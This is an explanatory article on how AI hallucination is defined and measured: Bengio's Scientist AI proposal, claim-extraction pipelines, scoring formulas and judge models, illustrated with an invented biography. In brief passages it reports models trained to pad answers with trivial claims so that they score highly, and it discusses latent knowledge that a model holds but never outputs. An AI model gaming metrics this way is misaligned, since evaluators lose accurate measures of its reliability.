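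If training succeeded perfectly, so that Q equaled Pₙ, a user couldn't get a more agreeable probability by sounding hopeful. The answers would also be consistent with each other, so the probabilities of f and "not f" would add up to 1 and no conjunction of statements would be more probable than any of its parts.

But the answers could still be wrong. Before anyone mentions the traffic counter, the honest answer about the bridge is 91%, even if cars were crossing all day. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad, or the available models don't fit the world. It need not be calibrated either, since Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only on average over worlds drawn from the prior. If the *Gazette* invents stories far more often than the prior allows for, the statements that get 91% because the *Gazette* reported them might be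 true only half the time.

An honest Predictor can therefore contribute to hallucinations in the factual sense. It only outputs probabilities, so a hallucination rate requires a rule for turning them into assertions. The paper describes a rule that outputs "True" when the probability is close enough to 1, "False" when it is close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. With cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.1, the system would output "True" for f before the user mentions the counter and "False" afterwards. If the probabilities were calibrated, at most 10% of the "True" outputs would be wrong in the long run, but without calibration, Q = Pₙ would not limit the error rate.

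### Why the answers should be accurate

Bengio and colleagues use "theorem" and "proposition" for results they deduce formally, and "claim" for conclusions that rest partly on informal argument. Their conclusion that the Predictor is accurate is a claim, and it depends on several premises.

At least one of the causal models must be correct. Suppose the *Gazette* is right 30% of the time, but the prior allows only 60% or 90%. More data would push the posterior towards 60% but never below it. The paper's defence is that its models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific theory. That seems fair, though a correct model millions of pages long would start with a tiny prior probability.

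The data must also be informative, meaning that as n grows, the dataset reveals everything about the causal structure of the world that observable facts could reveal. If the only records about the bridge came from the *Gazette*, a thousand more of its stories might not show whether the bridge is often empty or the *Gazette* just often says it is.

Another premise is that facts explain what people say better than other statements do. A fact about a chemical compound's properties can account for statements in many journals and languages, whereas a model without that fact must account for each statement separately. The Predictor must also generalize across language, since most statements that users ask about will not appear in the data. Bengio and colleagues point to the skills of existing language models and to the use of the same words to express both a hypothesis and the content of somebody's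 claim.

Finally, Q must get close to Pₙ. The paper defines a failure of "epistemic caution" as a case where Q is confident and the posterior Pₙ is not. At a tolerance of 0.1, that means Q is above 0.95 while Pₙ is below 0.90, or Q is below 0.05 while Pₙ is above 0.10. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare among users' questions as training continues. Every failure requires a gap of more than 0.05 between Q and Pₙ, and the proof assumes that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare, so nearly all of the difficulty is in that assumption.

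Most interesting questions can't be settled by deduction from the data, even with unlimited computation. For these, the paper offers a guarantee about the posterior. The statement "The posterior probability of rain is below 0.1" is true or false once the prior and dataset are fixed, even though the rain itself is uncertain. If Q is within 0.02 of the posterior and outputs 0.06, then the posterior lies between 0.04 and 0.08, so a user learns how strongly the evidence supports rain, but not whether it will rain.

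Nobody can compute Pₙ, since exact Bayesian inference is out of reach even for much smaller problems. Bengio and colleagues reply that their guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. In the meantime, the system can average over several sets of explanations, leave a safety margin around its answers, and abstain when its uncertainty is large. These precautions are sensible, but choosing a margin requires some idea of how far Q is from Pₙ, and they leave measuring that error to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a method for training a system to estimate the error. Researchers could test the method in small artificial worlds where the posterior is computable, though success there might not carry over to questions about history.

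### Knowledge that never reaches words

Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in 2021. A capable model might represent something internally but never output it, because training only shapes outputs that people can check.

The Scientist AI reduces this problem by requiring the Explainer to generate its hypotheses in natural language. The Predictor then assigns each hypothesis a probability, which contributes to the final answer. A plausible rationale that doesn't support the conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since some internal representations may not be expressible in words. Bengio described the result as an asymmetry in which "Unknown" gives the user little information, because the system may not output something it has inferred,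 but confident answers deserve trust if the system has enough data and computation.

That trust depends on the words keeping their ordinary meaning. During training, the factual form of f could come to mean "well-informed people would accept that no traffic crossed the bridge". This reading would explain most newspaper stories about as well as the intended one, perhaps better, because journalists write what well-informed people tell them. The probabilities could then be coherent but measure how likely well-informed people are to accept a claim, rather than how likely it is to be true.

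Bengio and colleagues respond that a deviant meaning would also have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and that it would make the overall explanation longer. This is convincing where measurements are plentiful, because a traffic counter's readings don't depend on what anyone accepts. It is weaker for psychology, history and society, where, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours, communication acts are usually the only evidence. When an audience member at his 2025 talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning and said he couldn't completely rule it out.

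### Who decides what counts as verified

Mislabelling a claim as a fact does far more damage than recording a false claim as speech. Suppose that the software preparing the data wrongly enters f, the bridge claim, as a factual observation. Since Pₙ conditions on every record in the dataset,

Pₙ(f | x) = P₀(f | x, Dₙ) = 1

for any context x with non-zero probability. The traffic counter can no longer lower the probability of f, and the posterior has to treat the counter as faulty. The Predictor could match this posterior exactly and count as perfectly honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and they recommend checks on data quality and more abstention where safety is at stake. But the posterior contains no trace of doubt about f that would prompt it to abstain.

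The boundary is also less clear than the definition suggests. The paper says it treats published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system isn't bound by the current consensus. Yet its example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is hard to describe as a single measurement, the output of a computation or a proof. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. This could be read as a hypothesis written in factual syntax, but LawZero's article doesn't make this clear.

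In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that language models could extract the verified facts with a little human oversight, starting with things that 99.9% of people would agree on. Bengio answered that this was exactly the plan. This is a practical way to begin, but it relies on agreement instead of measurement and proof, and at many times in history it would have assigned "The Sun orbits the Earth" a probability of 1.

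Labelling speech requires judgment too. If the *Gazette* had written "The mayor said that no traffic crossed the bridge", the software would need to decide whether the newspaper was asserting the claim or only reporting it. It would also have to recognise sarcasm and fiction, because the requirement that the Explainer consider whether a claim is true applies only when somebody asserts it. So the proposal still depends on recognising assertions, but when preparing the training data rather than when judging outputs.

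Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no complete algorithm. They suggest two ways to test whether a system trained on contextualized data has learned to separate facts from reported speech. One is to ask about the same claim in both forms and see whether the answers differ where they should. The other is to check that paraphrases and translations of a statement get the same probability. They intend the Predictor to be trained from scratch, but they say that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could also provide evidence.

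LawZero doesn't appear to have published any such test yet. The experimental paper featured on its *Research* page is about whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Bengio expects the first versions of the Scientist AI to be "scrappy" systems to which the mathematics probably won't apply. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

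## Finding the factual claims in generated text

Bengio and colleagues want software to label factual statements before a model trains on them. People who evaluate an existing model have to do something similar with its answers. Because the answers are ordinary prose, evaluators must find the claims before anyone can check them, and they now usually use another language model for this first step.

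Checking whole sentences is too coarse. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each biography into short claims, checked each claim against Wikipedia, and reported the share that was supported. Most later evaluators use the same method.

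### One biography, step by step

Suppose a user asks "Who was Marta Lindqvist?" and a model gives this answer (Lindqvist and everything about her are invented):

> Marta Lindqvist was a Swedish engineer, born in Uppsala in 1921. In 1950 she joined the Norrby shipyard, where she probably designed the ferry *Alva*. Her career should inspire us all. The Swedish engineer wrote two books, won the Ekman Medal in 1968 and died in Gothenburg in 1998. She worked with Ada Berg until she retired in 1975.

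Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a system that processes a model's answer to a question in stages. It first splits the answer into sentences and keeps the question and some neighbouring sentences as context for each one.

A language model then discards statements that nobody could verify, such as the opinion "Her career should inspire us all." Claimify also discards advice, speculation and vague introductions. If only part of a sentence is unverifiable, it removes just that part. For example, it cuts "mind blowing" from a sentence about the speed of a spinning neutron star and keeps the figure of 600 rotations per second.

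The next step is to resolve pronouns and other references. "She" in the second sentence and "the Swedish engineer" in the fourth can only mean Lindqvist. But the answer doesn't make clear whether Lindqvist or Berg retired in 1975. Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. Here they wouldn't, so it leaves out the whole sentence, including the clear part about working with Berg. This loses a claim, but guessing could be worse, because the checker might then mark the model wrong for something it never claimed.

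The language model then rewrites the remaining sentences as claims that make sense on their own:

| Sentence | What happens to it | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Lindqvist was Swedish. Lindqvist was an engineer. Lindqvist was born in Uppsala. Lindqvist was born in 1921. |
| 2 | Kept, with the name filled in | Lindqvist joined the Norrby shipyard in 1950. Lindqvist probably designed the ferry *Alva*. |
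| 3 | Dropped as opinion | None |
| 4 | Kept, with the name filled in | Lindqvist was Swedish. Lindqvist was an engineer. Lindqvist wrote two books. Lindqvist won the Ekman Medal in 1968. Lindqvist died in Gothenburg. Lindqvist died in 1998. |
| 5 | Dropped as ambiguous | None |

That makes twelve claims, but Lindqvist's nationality and profession each appear twice. Merging the repeats leaves ten.

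The table separates the year of Lindqvist's birth from the place and keeps the medal together with its year, but another careful annotator might do the opposite. Researchers often call such claims "atomic", but as Metropolitansky and Larson point out, there is no obvious place to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, and one could also extract "California exists". The annotation guidelines of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) describe the choice as subjective and only tell annotators to avoid splitting claims too finely.

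### How much context a claim needs

When a claim is taken out of its paragraph, the checker has only the claim and whatever evidence a search returns. It can't check "She joined the Norrby shipyard in 1950" without knowing who "she" is. Researchers use the term decontextualization for rewriting a claim so that it can be understood on its own, which is harder than just replacing pronouns.

Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. An extractor might produce the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete but omits the context of electric vehicles. A search might then find Smith opposing healthcare regulation, and the checker would call the claim false. By contrast, a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount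 looks incomplete but causes no trouble, because only one court fits.

The Claimify evaluation tests whether an extracted claim has enough context by checking whether adding more changes the verdict. For each claim, a language model writes a second version with as much context as possible. The system then searches for evidence on each version separately and compares the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts disagreed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of the claims from three other extractors. Some of these disagreements may come from chance differences between the two searches. Even so, a problem that affects roughly one claim in eight is large compared with the differences that leaderboards report.

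### From claims to a score

Let N be the number of claims in a response and S the number that the reference supports. The response's factual precision is

P = S / N

and a model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts that it answers:

FActScore = E[S / N | the model responds]

The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong year of death lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. It also assumes that whether the reference supports a claim is beyond debate, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions reasonably well.

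In the human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These models are obsolete, but their scores show how much the choice of denominator matters. Annotators could also label a claim irrelevant to the prompt, and the published percentages are consistent only if irrelevant claims count as failures. PerplexityAI's labels were 64.9% supported, 11.1% not supported and 14.8% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Excluding the irrelevant claims would raise its score to about 85%.

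Precision also rewards brevity. A biography consisting of "Lindqvist was an engineer" would score 100%, and a refusal wouldn't enter the average at all. SAFE, an evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a measure of recall. It sets a number K of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose the reference supports 8 of Lindqvist's 10 claims and K is 16. Then P = 0.8, R_K = 0.5 and F1@K = 0.62, while the one-claim biography gets 0.12. If K is 8, the longer answer gets 0.89. The formula does not determine K. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the median number of claims in the responses of all the models under test, so adding a wordy model to the comparison can change another model's score. Recall here also measures only the number of supported claims, so eight facts about Lindqvist's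 shoes would count as much as eight about her ships.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) avoids K by scoring the decision to answer. It defines a hallucination score, the average share of unsupported claims when the model responds, and a separate response ratio, and combines the two in a utility score. On tasks where the model should answer, a response's score is its precision and an abstention scores 0. On tasks where it should decline, such as describing a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, an abstention scores 1 and an answer scores 0. A model that responds to half of the questions it should answer, with 90% precision, therefore gets a utility of 0.45 on them. A model that responds to all of them with 80% precision gets 0.80, although its hallucination score is twice as high.

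HALoGEN also changes the unit to suit the task. In computer code, the unit is an imported package, which a program looks up in the Python Package Index. In a list of references, it is the title of a paper. These units are much easier to agree on than "one piece of information", but the check covers only whether the package or paper exists, so a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support would pass.

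None of these formulas specifies how to count claims with inconclusive evidence. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and was inconclusive for 42%. Their metric, VeriScore, counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. The detection system in *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats unverifiable cases as free of hallucination when computing its results. For the 320 claims, these two conventions would give error rates of 45% and about 3%, respectively.

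### Padding

Padding can also inflate the score on a metric that counts claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden repeating "Biden is a human" ten times gets perfect precision. They found that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements could easily score above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

Their filter, Core, works between extraction and checking. It gives each claim i a weight wᵢ and a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the claim stays and 0 if it goes. It then maximizes

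Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse

Core also requires that most of the selected claims follow from the original text (a user can adjust the exact share). The constraint on pairs removes repeats, including partial ones. For example, "Lindqvist was born in 1921" entails "Lindqvist was born", so the two can't both count. The weight is based on −log P(claim | trivial facts), where the trivial facts are statements like "Lindqvist is a person". A claim that is nearly certain given those facts has a weight close to zero. Core therefore needs a model that estimates these probabilities well, and its score depends partly on a judgment about what is interesting.

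### Testing the extractors

VeriScore was a response to SAFE, which extracts everything. SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and drew four overlapping claims from a single statement that Longwood House is one of the world's best Napoleonic museums. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe one event or state, including any necessary modifiers such as time and place. Song and colleagues showed both sets of claims to three raters, who preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. But the raters had to weigh verifiable against unverifiable content in a single choice, so the result is weak evidence of how many claims VeriScore misses.

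Metropolitansky and Larson measured this separately. Human annotators labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences, taken from 396 long Microsoft Copilot answers, contained a factual claim. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then broke sentences into elements. For example, in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", the two numbers are verifiable elements and "iconic" is not. The table gives the results for three extractors, all running on GPT-4o.

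| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable elements captured | Unverifiable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

VeriScore's claims are nearly always faithful, but it misses more than 40% of the claims it should find. Claimify best balances faithfulness and coverage, but its developers designed the test, and one of them was an annotator who settled disagreements. They used a language model for most of the judgments. In samples they reviewed by hand, they agreed with 75 of its 80 entailment labels and 97% of its coverage labels.

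Independent work supports the result for VeriScore. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran several extractors on 300 chatbot answers to medical questions, all rewritten from doctors' replies. VeriScore found no claims in 14.7% of the answers. FActScore's method produced an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore's 13.6, and VeriScore's 3.9. The researchers labelled every claim from three of the answers by hand. Only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers is a tiny sample, but it shows that an extractor can produce a high share of valid claims while finding few of them.

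A simple way to combine the two is to count the extracted claims that the original text supports. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) call this DecompScore in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. On the same set of biographies, different methods averaged from 20.0 to 42.3 supported claims, and the FActScores also changed with the method. I wouldn't use DecompScore alone to choose an extractor, since it gives extra credit for extracting "Lindqvist was born" in addition to the claim that gives the birth year.

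The newest comparison tests whether the final scores match human ones. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, scored 157 ChatGPT biographies with VeriScore, their own TriQua, and RefChecker, which extracts triples such as ("France", "located in", "Europe"). Correlations with the human scores were between 0.86 and 0.91. The average error on a single biography was 8 to 10 percentage points, which is large for judging whether a particular answer is reliable. Averages over many answers can be much closer because errors partly cancel. For example, Min and colleagues' automatic version came within 2% of the human FActScore for a whole model.

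### How the unit changes the score

Suppose the reference supports all ten claims in Lindqvist's biography except the years of her medal and death. The score is then 8/10. Someone could split "Lindqvist joined the Norrby shipyard in 1950" into four true claims: that she worked at a shipyard, that it was called Norrby, that she joined it, and that she did so in 1950. This would raise the score to 11/13, even though the biography hasn't changed.

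| Unit | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |
| Sentences with claims | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Claims, repeats merged | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Claims, repeats counted | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Claims, one true claim split into four | 11 of 13 | 0.85 |

Splitting a false claim can also raise the score. "Lindqvist won the Ekman Medal" is true, so separating it from the wrong year gives 9/11, or 0.82. TriQua systematically splits claims into a core triple and a list of qualifiers, such as a date or an exclusion. It scores each part separately, so one wrong date doesn't make the rest count as false. With the largest Qwen model, this reduced the average error against human scores from 0.092 to 0.082. But the annotators who produced those scores had also split biographies finely, so the result can't show that the finer unit is the right one.

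Splitting text into finer claims doesn't reliably make checking more accurate either. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims before checking them made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that checking short claims whole gave the best overall results, ahead of all three splitting methods. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting significantly improves checking only if each smaller claim comes with its own matching evidence, and often makes it worse if the checker gets the same evidence every time. A long biography still needs splitting, since no single verdict describes it well, but there seems to be little reason to split a sentence that a good checker can handle whole.

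### Verdicts on whole responses

A user who is about to act on an answer may care less about the share of false claims than about whether there are any. JointCQ turns the first kind of label into the second. Let h(c) be 1 if the checker marks claim c as hallucinated. A sentence s is hallucinated if any claim matched to it is, and a response r is hallucinated if any of its sentences is:

H(s) = 1 if h(c) = 1 for some claim c matched to s, and 0 otherwise

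H(r) = 1 if H(s) = 1 for some sentence s in r, and 0 otherwise

This count doesn't change when somebody splits a true claim into four. It depends heavily on length instead. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false and the errors are independent, a response with 30 claims has at least one error with probability

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

If each response makes 30 claims and errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of its claims right will make at least one error in nearly half of its responses. Real errors are not independent, since a model that confuses two people will get many details wrong at once. At the same accuracy, only 2% of responses would contain errors if the errors all fell in as few responses as possible, and 60% would if no response contained more than one. Calculating the share of responses with errors from the share of incorrect claims, or the reverse, therefore requires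 knowing how errors cluster.

The checker's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently, it will flag about 60% of 30-claim responses in which every claim is true. JointCQ's response-level verdicts matched the labels for 74.2% of answers on one benchmark and 80.6% on another. Its main innovation is to write a search query along with each claim, because even well-written claims often make poor queries. Searching with the claims themselves lowered its sentence-level F1 score by 4.8 points.

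Some newer judges skip extraction and give a verdict on the response directly. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue et al., 2026) compares five "decision models" with the generative model gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items from six datasets. A decision model chooses between fixed labels and gives a probability for each, without writing an explanation. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated items a judge catches and the share of clean items it passes. On factual contradictions, gpt-6-sol reached 81.6% and the best decision model, pplx, reached 78.9%. On responses that conflict with a supplied source, both reached about 82.7%. Pplx costs about 0.5% as much per item as gpt-6-sol.

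The two tied judges make opposite kinds of mistakes. On the source-conflict items, pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. About 35% of these responses were hallucinated, but with these error rates pplx would give a hallucination rate of 26% and gpt-6-sol one of 52%. Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate from an automated judge should therefore also publish both of the judge's error rates.

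The judges' stated confidence doesn't solve this. gpt-6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors, averaged over five types of hallucination. Passing the least certain cases from one decision model to another helped on factual errors and source conflicts, where it matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of the cost. It still did worse than gpt-6-sol on contradictions within a response and on failures to follow instructions.

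### Errors that checking cannot repair

Systems that extract claims also usually can't detect errors introduced during extraction, because the checker compares the claims with evidence and doesn't have access to the original text.

If the extractor misses the false claim that Lindqvist died in 1998, her biography's score rises from 8/10 to 8/9. If it shortens "won the Ekman Medal in 1968" to "won the Ekman Medal", the false year disappears and the score rises to 9/10. The score also rises to 9/10 if the extractor replaces the false year with the correct one. To prevent this, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the extractor to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong or contradictory. This makes silent corrections less likely, but it also leaves pronouns such as "she" unresolved.

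Other extraction errors make the model look worse. If the extractor drops "probably" from the claim about the *Alva*, the checker may reject a certainty that the model never expressed. The extractor can also turn a condition into a claim. Huang and colleagues show a sentence that begins "If the tests are rare or uncommon", from which FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare". Misreading a pronoun can also produce a false claim that the model didn't make, such as one that says Lindqvist retired when it was Berg.

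The only remedy is to compare the claims with the original text before looking for evidence. An entailment test catches the dropped "probably", because "probably designed" doesn't imply "designed", but it misses the dropped year, because winning a medal in 1968 implies winning it. So an extractor can have 99% of its claims entailed by the text and still leave out false details. Finding these omissions takes a coverage test. Claimify, the most balanced extractor in that comparison, still missed about 12% of the verifiable elements. If it misses false elements as often as true ones, there is about a 12% chance that even a perfect checker would find no error in a response with a single false element.

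## What a claim is checked against

Measuring the error rate of a list of claims requires choosing what to compare the claims with. Liu and colleagues build their unified definition of hallucination around this choice. They argue that people who evaluate summaries, factual answers and AI agents already share one definition and differ only in how they specify its parts.

The central part is a reference world model, W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and R is a set of rules about which states and histories can go together. Despite the grand name, W can be a single document. It can also be a database, a web page or a chess program. A view function V selects the part of W that the model gets to see for a given input x, which is the whole article for a summary and nothing at all for a bare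 factual question. A conflict policy P determines which source wins when two disagree. Given W and P, a truth function assigns one of three values to each claim c:

T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

An output y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(x, y).

In one example, the prompt contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model responds that he is fictional and has no real address. If W is the passage and P gives the passage priority over outside knowledge, then "Holmes has no real address" is false and the response is a hallucination. If W is the real world, the whole response is true and is not a hallucination. If W includes both the passage and general knowledge, the verdict depends on P.

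The rules in R can also determine a verdict. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the reference is a news article about a company's quarterly results, and R includes the rule that the article is a complete and authoritative description of the events. A summary claims that the company exceeded analysts' expectations, but the article reports that it missed them, so the claim is false even without the rule. Suppose the summary also gave the CEO's correct age, which the article never mentions. If "complete" means that nothing outside the article counts as true, this detail is also false. Without the rule, it would be "unknown" and would not count as a hallucination. The framework therefore needs a rule like this to cover the older definition from summarisation, in which a true but unsupported detail is a hallucination.

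### Four references, four verdicts

Evaluators mostly use one of four references: a supplied source, facts about the world, the training data, or the model's own knowledge. A claim about Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer, can be supported by one of these and not by another. Suppose a user supplies a short obituary that mentions her birth in Uppsala but not her books, her medal or her first job. The training data include a biography that covers her birth, her books and, with the wrong year, her medal. An archive that opened last month shows that her first job was in Malmö. The model has learned everything in the biography, and it guesses Malmö by luck.

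| Claim | Obituary | World | Training data | Model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Uppsala (true and in the source) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrote two books (true but absent from the source) | Hallucination | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| First job in Malmö (true but absent from the training data) | Hallucination | Passes | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Won the Ekman Medal in 1968 (false but in the training data) | Hallucination | Hallucination | Passes | Passes |

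The obituary column counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination. If it counted only contradictions, the claims about the books, the job and the medal would be "unknown", and so not hallucinations.

The claim about the books causes trouble in practice, because many benchmarks of factual questions come with very short reference answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two competing criteria for an answer a and a reference R (here the set of reference answers) as follows:

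- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if R fails to support some claim in a.
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if R contradicts some claim in a, or if some specific, verifiable claim in a is untrue.

A correct answer with an extra true detail gets 1 from the first formula and 0 from the second. To find out which criterion automated labels follow, the researchers had a person judge the factual correctness of 900 answers from three small open models to 300 questions. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Automated labels agreed substantially less with the human ones. When language models were prompted to look for unsupported content, most of their mistakes were correct answers flagged as hallucinations. A prompt about factual correctness reduced this bias for most pairings of judge and answering model. So benchmarks meant to measure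 factual errors may partly measure how much true detail a model adds.

### Training data as the reference

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. They call agreement with the world "factuality" and treat it as a separate problem. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This was false by December 2024, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but they don't count the answer as a hallucination. "Cape Town" would be a hallucination, because nothing in the training data supports it.

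The best argument for this definition is that the two failures need different remedies. Newer information can fix outdated answers, but a model that invents a host city needs to learn when to abstain. However, the person asking gets a wrong answer either way. The definition is also very permissive, because Bang and colleagues accept a claim if any part of the training data supports it. If that data included the Flat Earth Society's website, a model could say that the Earth is flat and, under this definition, would not be hallucinating.

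It is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. To test information that is certainly missing from the training data, the benchmark asks about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and checks whether the model answers as if they did. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tests but describes the reference as knowledge that the model is "expected" to have met in training. This describes what the tests measure more accurately, but it also involves a judgment about what a model ought to know.

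Even when the data can be searched, deciding what counts as support is difficult. Ravichander and colleagues searched public data for the names of non-existent Python packages that models had tried to import. For OLMo, the only model in the comparison with public training data, 28 of 73 invented names occurred in that data. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 occurred in C4, a public web corpus that may resemble its training data. But many of the names referred to something else, such as a file in somebody's own project or a function inside another package, so their presence in the data did not support the claim that anyone can install a package by that name.

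Ravichander and colleagues therefore use training data to sort errors after finding them by other means. An error is Type A if the data contained the correct fact, Type B if they contained the false claim or a fact the model took out of context, and Type C if they contained neither. Wrong claims about where US senators studied were often Type A.

### What the model can recall

The model's own knowledge might seem a fairer standard, but there is no list of it to consult. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test it by asking again. They put each question to the model in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings, and add no hints. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

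- Semantic illusion: at least one variant produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variant produces the correct answer, but at least one produces something like "I don't know".
- Confabulation: every variant produces a wrong answer without any sign of doubt.

Only the first and last count as hallucinations. The name "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology puzzle in which people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

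This scheme still decides what counts as an error by checking the answer against the world, and uses the model's knowledge only to classify the error. The lucky guess of Malmö in the Lindqvist example would pass, and the wrong year for her medal would be a confabulation. The labels also depend on how many variants one tries. Extra paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues describe their confabulation rate as an upper bound on missing knowledge.

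A more serious problem is guessing. If a model guesses correctly 5% of the time, and its guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, so the test would usually count lucky guesses as knowledge. This scenario is plausible because the Gemma model answered the median semantic-illusion question correctly on only 17% of paraphrases, and the Llama model on only 13%.

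### An experiment with private training

A developer can reasonably use the training data as the reference when checking whether a model has learned what it was shown. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) call the training set the "sole source of truth" and say that a model hallucinates if it generates a claim its training data don't support. Even a correct claim is therefore a hallucination if it is absent from the data.

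They used this definition to study differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the result. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set Y of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy. In practice, the software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise at every training step. A model trained this way might learn fewer rare facts and generate fewer claims. The question was whether it would generate fabricated claims instead.

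They took GPT-J 6B, an older model whose public training data contain nothing from after 2020, and fine-tuned it on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that were created after the cutoff. They then gave the model each title, had it write the article, split the result into claims and computed the average percentage that the real article supported:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
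|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training removed most or all of the benefit of fine-tuning. The differences from the non-private model were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. The gap was larger for VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained privately from the start with ε = 2. It scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, while Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, scored 51.9% and 50.4%. The two models were trained on different data, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

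These scores don't quite measure what the definition describes. Under the definition, a claim passes if it appears anywhere in the training data, but the software checked each claim against one Wikipedia article. A true statement the model learned from a different article would count against the model. This probably affects the absolute percentages more than the comparisons between models.

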